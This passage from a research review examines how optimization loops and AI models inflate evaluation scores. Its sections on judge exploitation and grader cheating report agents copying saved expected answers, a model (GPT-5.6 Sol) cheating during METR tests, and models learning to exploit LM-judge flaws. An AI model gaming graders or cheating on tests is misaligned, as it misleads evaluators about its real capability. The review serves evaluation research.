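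When the search runs in a loop, noise alone can lower the true score, because most candidates may be worse than the version they would replace. In best-of-n, by contrast, independent noise can't make the winner worse, on average, than the candidates it beat. Suppose every proposal lowers true accuracy by 2 points, the measured change has a standard deviation of 8 points, and the evaluator tests one proposal per round on new items. The evaluator will accept about 40% of the proposals, so after 20 rounds true accuracy will have fallen by about 16 points, even though every accepted change looked like a gain.

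The main experiments showed almost no fall in held-out accuracy. It had appeared to fall in exploratory runs on Banking77, but in the registered runs it ended only 0.6 points below its start, within the margin of error, while the score on the 16 selection items rose by 12.5 points.

Reusing the items may have limited score inflation. Once the current version has a lucky score on 16 items, every later version has to beat that score on the same items. With 16 items, changes accepted in the first generation overstated their gain by an average of 9.1 points. After 11 to 20 generations, total inflation was 13.6 points, so the later generations added only about half as much again. The paper calls this possible mechanism lock-in and says that its experiments did not isolate it as the cause.

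### Stricter acceptance or fresh scoring

An evaluator might try to prevent inflation by requiring stronger evidence before accepting a change. The researchers tested three such rules. The first required a statistically significant improvement. The second set its threshold using a pilot run. The third picked the best version on half of the items and accepted it only if it also won on the other half.

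None of them reliably improved held-out accuracy over whole runs. With 16 items, the pilot-based rule and the split-half rule ended 2.1 and 1.6 points below the simple loop on average, and neither difference was statistically clear. The significance test lowered accuracy on TREC by 7.4 and 12.3 points for the two models tested, because it rejected most of the real gains.

Scoring fresh items at the end was more useful. The researchers scored the starting and current instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the nominal search budget. It removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still about as large as many of the real gains, and measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items.

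The problem can be worse for evaluators who start from a good prompt, because there is less real improvement to find. The researchers tested this with Qwen3.5-4B, using their own loop and GEPA, a published optimizer that uses a language model to analyze failures and keeps a pool of revised prompts. Each row in the table averages only a few runs.

| Search from a strong prompt | Selection items | Task | Gain on selection items | Gain on held-out items |
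|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loop | 16 | TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Simple loop | 16 | Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Simple loop | 256 | TREC | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Simple loop | 256 | Banking77 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA | 16 | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| GEPA | 16 | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| GEPA | 256 | TREC | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA | 256 | Banking77 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

With 16 items, nearly all of the reported improvement was inflation. These loops used an exact scorer, so an evaluator with an unreliable judge would also have to deal with the judge's errors.

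### How far independent sampling predicts adaptive search

The same paper tests whether a formula for independent candidates can predict inflation in an adaptive loop. The formula assumes that each comparison uses fresh items. It worked well on average for changes accepted in the first generation, before the search had adapted. With 16 items, it predicted an overstatement of 9.0 points, and the observed overstatement was 9.1. For changes that replaced an already selected version, it predicted 9.7 points, but the observed overstatement was 5.2.

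Where GEPA's inflation was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the amount predicted from independent sampling, probably because GEPA uses the same items to choose which prompts enter its pool and later to pick the winner. MIPROv2, an optimizer that searches a fixed set of instructions, had 5.5 points of inflation on TREC with 16 items, against a prediction of 9.0. Independent sampling was therefore a rough guide to the inflation due to luck in these searches, usually within a factor of about two, but adapting could make the inflation larger or smaller.

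*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) compared adaptive and random searches for bonus rewards to help small reinforcement-learning agents learn tasks in a grid world. Twelve numbers defined each reward. Random search tried 120 rewards drawn in advance. The adaptive method, CMA-ES, also tried 120, in 12 generations of ten, and shifted each new generation towards the rewards that had scored well.

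Each reward's search score came from three training runs on each of two tasks. Metoyer then retested the top three rewards from each method, using ten new random seeds per task.

| Method | Score during search | Score on new seeds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.707 | 0.587 | −0.120 |
| Adaptive | 0.692 | 0.596 | −0.096 |
| Adaptive | 0.676 | 0.497 | −0.179 |
| Random | 0.610 | 0.632 | +0.022 |
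| Random | 0.584 | 0.626 | +0.042 |
| Random | 0.510 | 0.619 | +0.108 |

All three adaptive finalists scored lower on new seeds and all three random finalists scored higher, which reversed the order of the two groups. This doesn't establish that adaptive search causes more inflation. Metoyer calls the winner's-curse explanation post hoc and notes that it doesn't predict the rises. The random finalists were also the best of 120, so selection on noise should have lowered their scores too. The second test used different seeds for each group, which could explain part of the pattern, but Metoyer did not test this.

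The study also ran only one search of each kind. In a later comparison on common seeds, the two winners showed no clear difference on the search tasks, but the adaptive winner scored higher on a third task, 0.457 against 0.298. The adaptive search had therefore found something useful, even though its search scores were too high. The study is good evidence that search scores can misrank candidates, but weak evidence that adapting adds inflation.

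### Changes that please the judge

Testing on new tasks or in new runs does not expose a judge's consistent mistakes. Taneja (2025), in *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem*, searched for better GPT-4o prompts, with GPT-5 judging the answers to some tasks. On reasoning questions, the score rose from 40% to 80% on the five examples used for the search and from 20% to 50% on ten new ones. With so few examples, the difference between the two gains means little. GPT-5 judged both sets, so a prompt that merely suited its biases would have raised both scores.

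*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running automated prompt-improvement loops on contract analysis, compliance review and code assessment. In one case, a judge's pass rate more than tripled with no gain in precision. The optimizer had made the system begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of the judge's preferred terms. Wahi says nothing in the earlier edits had pointed to this weakness. The search found it because using the right vocabulary raised the score more easily than improving the analysis did.

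Testing on new contracts would not have exposed the problem, since every new explanation would have opened with the same passage. On Wahi's largest test set, a different optimization raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for the search and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. The similar gains are decent evidence that the changes weren't fitted to particular contracts. But a language model judged both groups, so the result can't rule out changes that raised the pass rate without improving the outputs.

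Independent sampling is much less likely to reach such an extreme. Suppose a judge overrates six features, and each occurs independently in one answer in ten. One answer in a million has all six, so the best of 300 answers will usually have three or four. Now suppose each feature raises the score by itself, and a loop keeps every feature it finds. It will have all six after about 24 attempts on average. A curve measured on independent samples could badly underestimate the score inflation from this search, because best-of-n would need about a million samples to find an answer with all six features.

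Tuning a judge is also a search. Wahi revised a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to reference ratings. The judge's ratings matched 80% of the reference ratings on the 15 code directories used for tuning, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54. If the 54 include those 15, as the paper implies, the match rate on the other 39 was about 41%. The reference ratings may explain part of the drop, because engineers rated only 15 of the directories and a model tuned to their ratings rated the rest.

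Four rewrites of the judge's rubric left agreement on the full set between 42.6% and 46.3%, no better than at the start. Agreement reached 51.9% only after Wahi required the judge to explain its reasons before giving a score. An evaluator who revises her rubric until it fits her labelled answers needs new labels to measure the judge's accuracy.

Wahi's paper is a field report by one author, with test sets of 9 to 100 cases and pass rates from single runs. It shows that these failures happen in working systems, but not how often.

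Li and colleagues encountered the problem in a search much closer to our evaluator's, in which a trained investigator model writes prompts for a target model. They report "some instances of reward hacking against LM judges" but give no count. They acknowledge that the grader in one of their tests produces some false positives. Their published success rates, many above 80%, could therefore be slightly or badly inflated.

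### Predicting which flaw the search will find

Gao's curves describe how the gold score changes with the amount of optimization, but not which of a judge's mistakes will cause a fall. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict this for reinforcement learning before training began. A model can learn to exploit a mistake only if it sometimes produces the output that triggers it and the judge then accepts that output. They therefore multiply two rates:

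exposure = (share of the starting model's responses that show the pattern) × (share of those that the judge wrongly accepts)

Suppose a judge accepts one kind of worthless answer 90% of the time, but the model produces it in only 0.3% of responses. The judge accepts another kind only 40% of the time, but it makes up 4% of responses. With 256 responses per training step, the first kind earns 0.7 rewards per step on average and the second earns 4.1. The model should learn to exploit the second kind first, even though the judge accepts a larger share of the first.

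Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with a language-model judge as the only source of reward. A hidden rule-based checker recorded which answers were correct. The researchers tracked 14 known kinds of worthless answer, such as bare claims to be correct. The model produced these only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on data containing them. They varied the amounts of these answers in the data between runs, which changed how often the model produced each kind while the judge stayed the same.

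The model learned to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. In 6 of the 12, this was also the pattern the judge accepted most often, and in 2 of the 12, it was the pattern the model produced most often.

Overall accuracy poorly predicted whether the model would exploit a judge. One judge was 97.9% accurate on the model's ordinary answers, but the model exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model exploited another judge, which was 93.3% accurate, in only one of three runs.

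Unlike a smooth curve, these results show a delay before the damage starts. In the main runs, the model never exploited a pattern that began with fewer than about two expected rewards per training step. Above that level, doubling that initial rate roughly halved the time before exploitation began. The judge's score could therefore look reliable for many steps before a single pattern spread through the responses. An average over many prompts and flaws might still look smooth, which could be one reason Gao's formula worked well.

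Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares each response with seven others to the same question, so an accepted response counts for more when most of the others fail. On hard problems, a worthless answer that the judge accepted influenced training about 2.6 times as much as on easy ones. Dangerous-capability tests are often hard for the model too, so an investigator model trained this way may be especially likely to learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

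Fixing one flaw gave little protection. In two 300-step training runs, the researchers blocked the pattern the model had previously exploited, and the model began exploiting another only 10 and 20 steps later than before. The model could also switch from one pattern to another that the judge accepted more often, so the first flaw an evaluator notices may not be the one that eventually dominates.

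It is less clear how well exposure would predict an evaluator's search. Reinforcement learning shifts a model's habits gradually, so how often a habit appears at the start matters. A single prompt edit can put a rare phrase into every answer, as it did in Wahi's loop. The study also used one small model with patterns the researchers had planted.

An evaluator could still use part of the method by having experts look at unselected answers and sort by type the ones the judge wrongly passed. The most common types are the most likely to grow as she searches. But she would miss the rare ones, because all 14 patterns together appeared in only about one in 9,200 responses before the researchers planted them.

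### Models that exploit the grader themselves

A model can also inflate its score by cheating, without any search by the evaluator. In some of Wahi's early tests, agents with access to files found saved results from previous evaluations and copied the expected answers. They passed all 47 contract cases. Without those files and tools, the same system passed 68.1%. The cheating was exposed because a labelling mistake had made the expected answer to one case nonsensical, so no honest analysis could have passed it. Wahi now includes such cases on purpose.

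METR found a much larger effect in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. For this model the estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR doesn't consider these figures robust.

The highest figure is more than 23 times the lowest because of how METR counted the model's cheating. This isn't search inflation, which would come from METR trying many configurations and keeping the best. Cheating at the model's ordinary rate would inflate the score even for a single unselected attempt. Deliberate cheating is also closer to the adversarial case, which Gao and colleagues did not expect their experiments to capture.

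Search can still multiply the effect of cheating, because every extra attempt is another chance for a cheat that the judge misses. To separate the effect of search from the underlying rate of cheating, the evaluator should have people check both a random sample of single attempts and the results the search selected, using the same definition of cheating for both.
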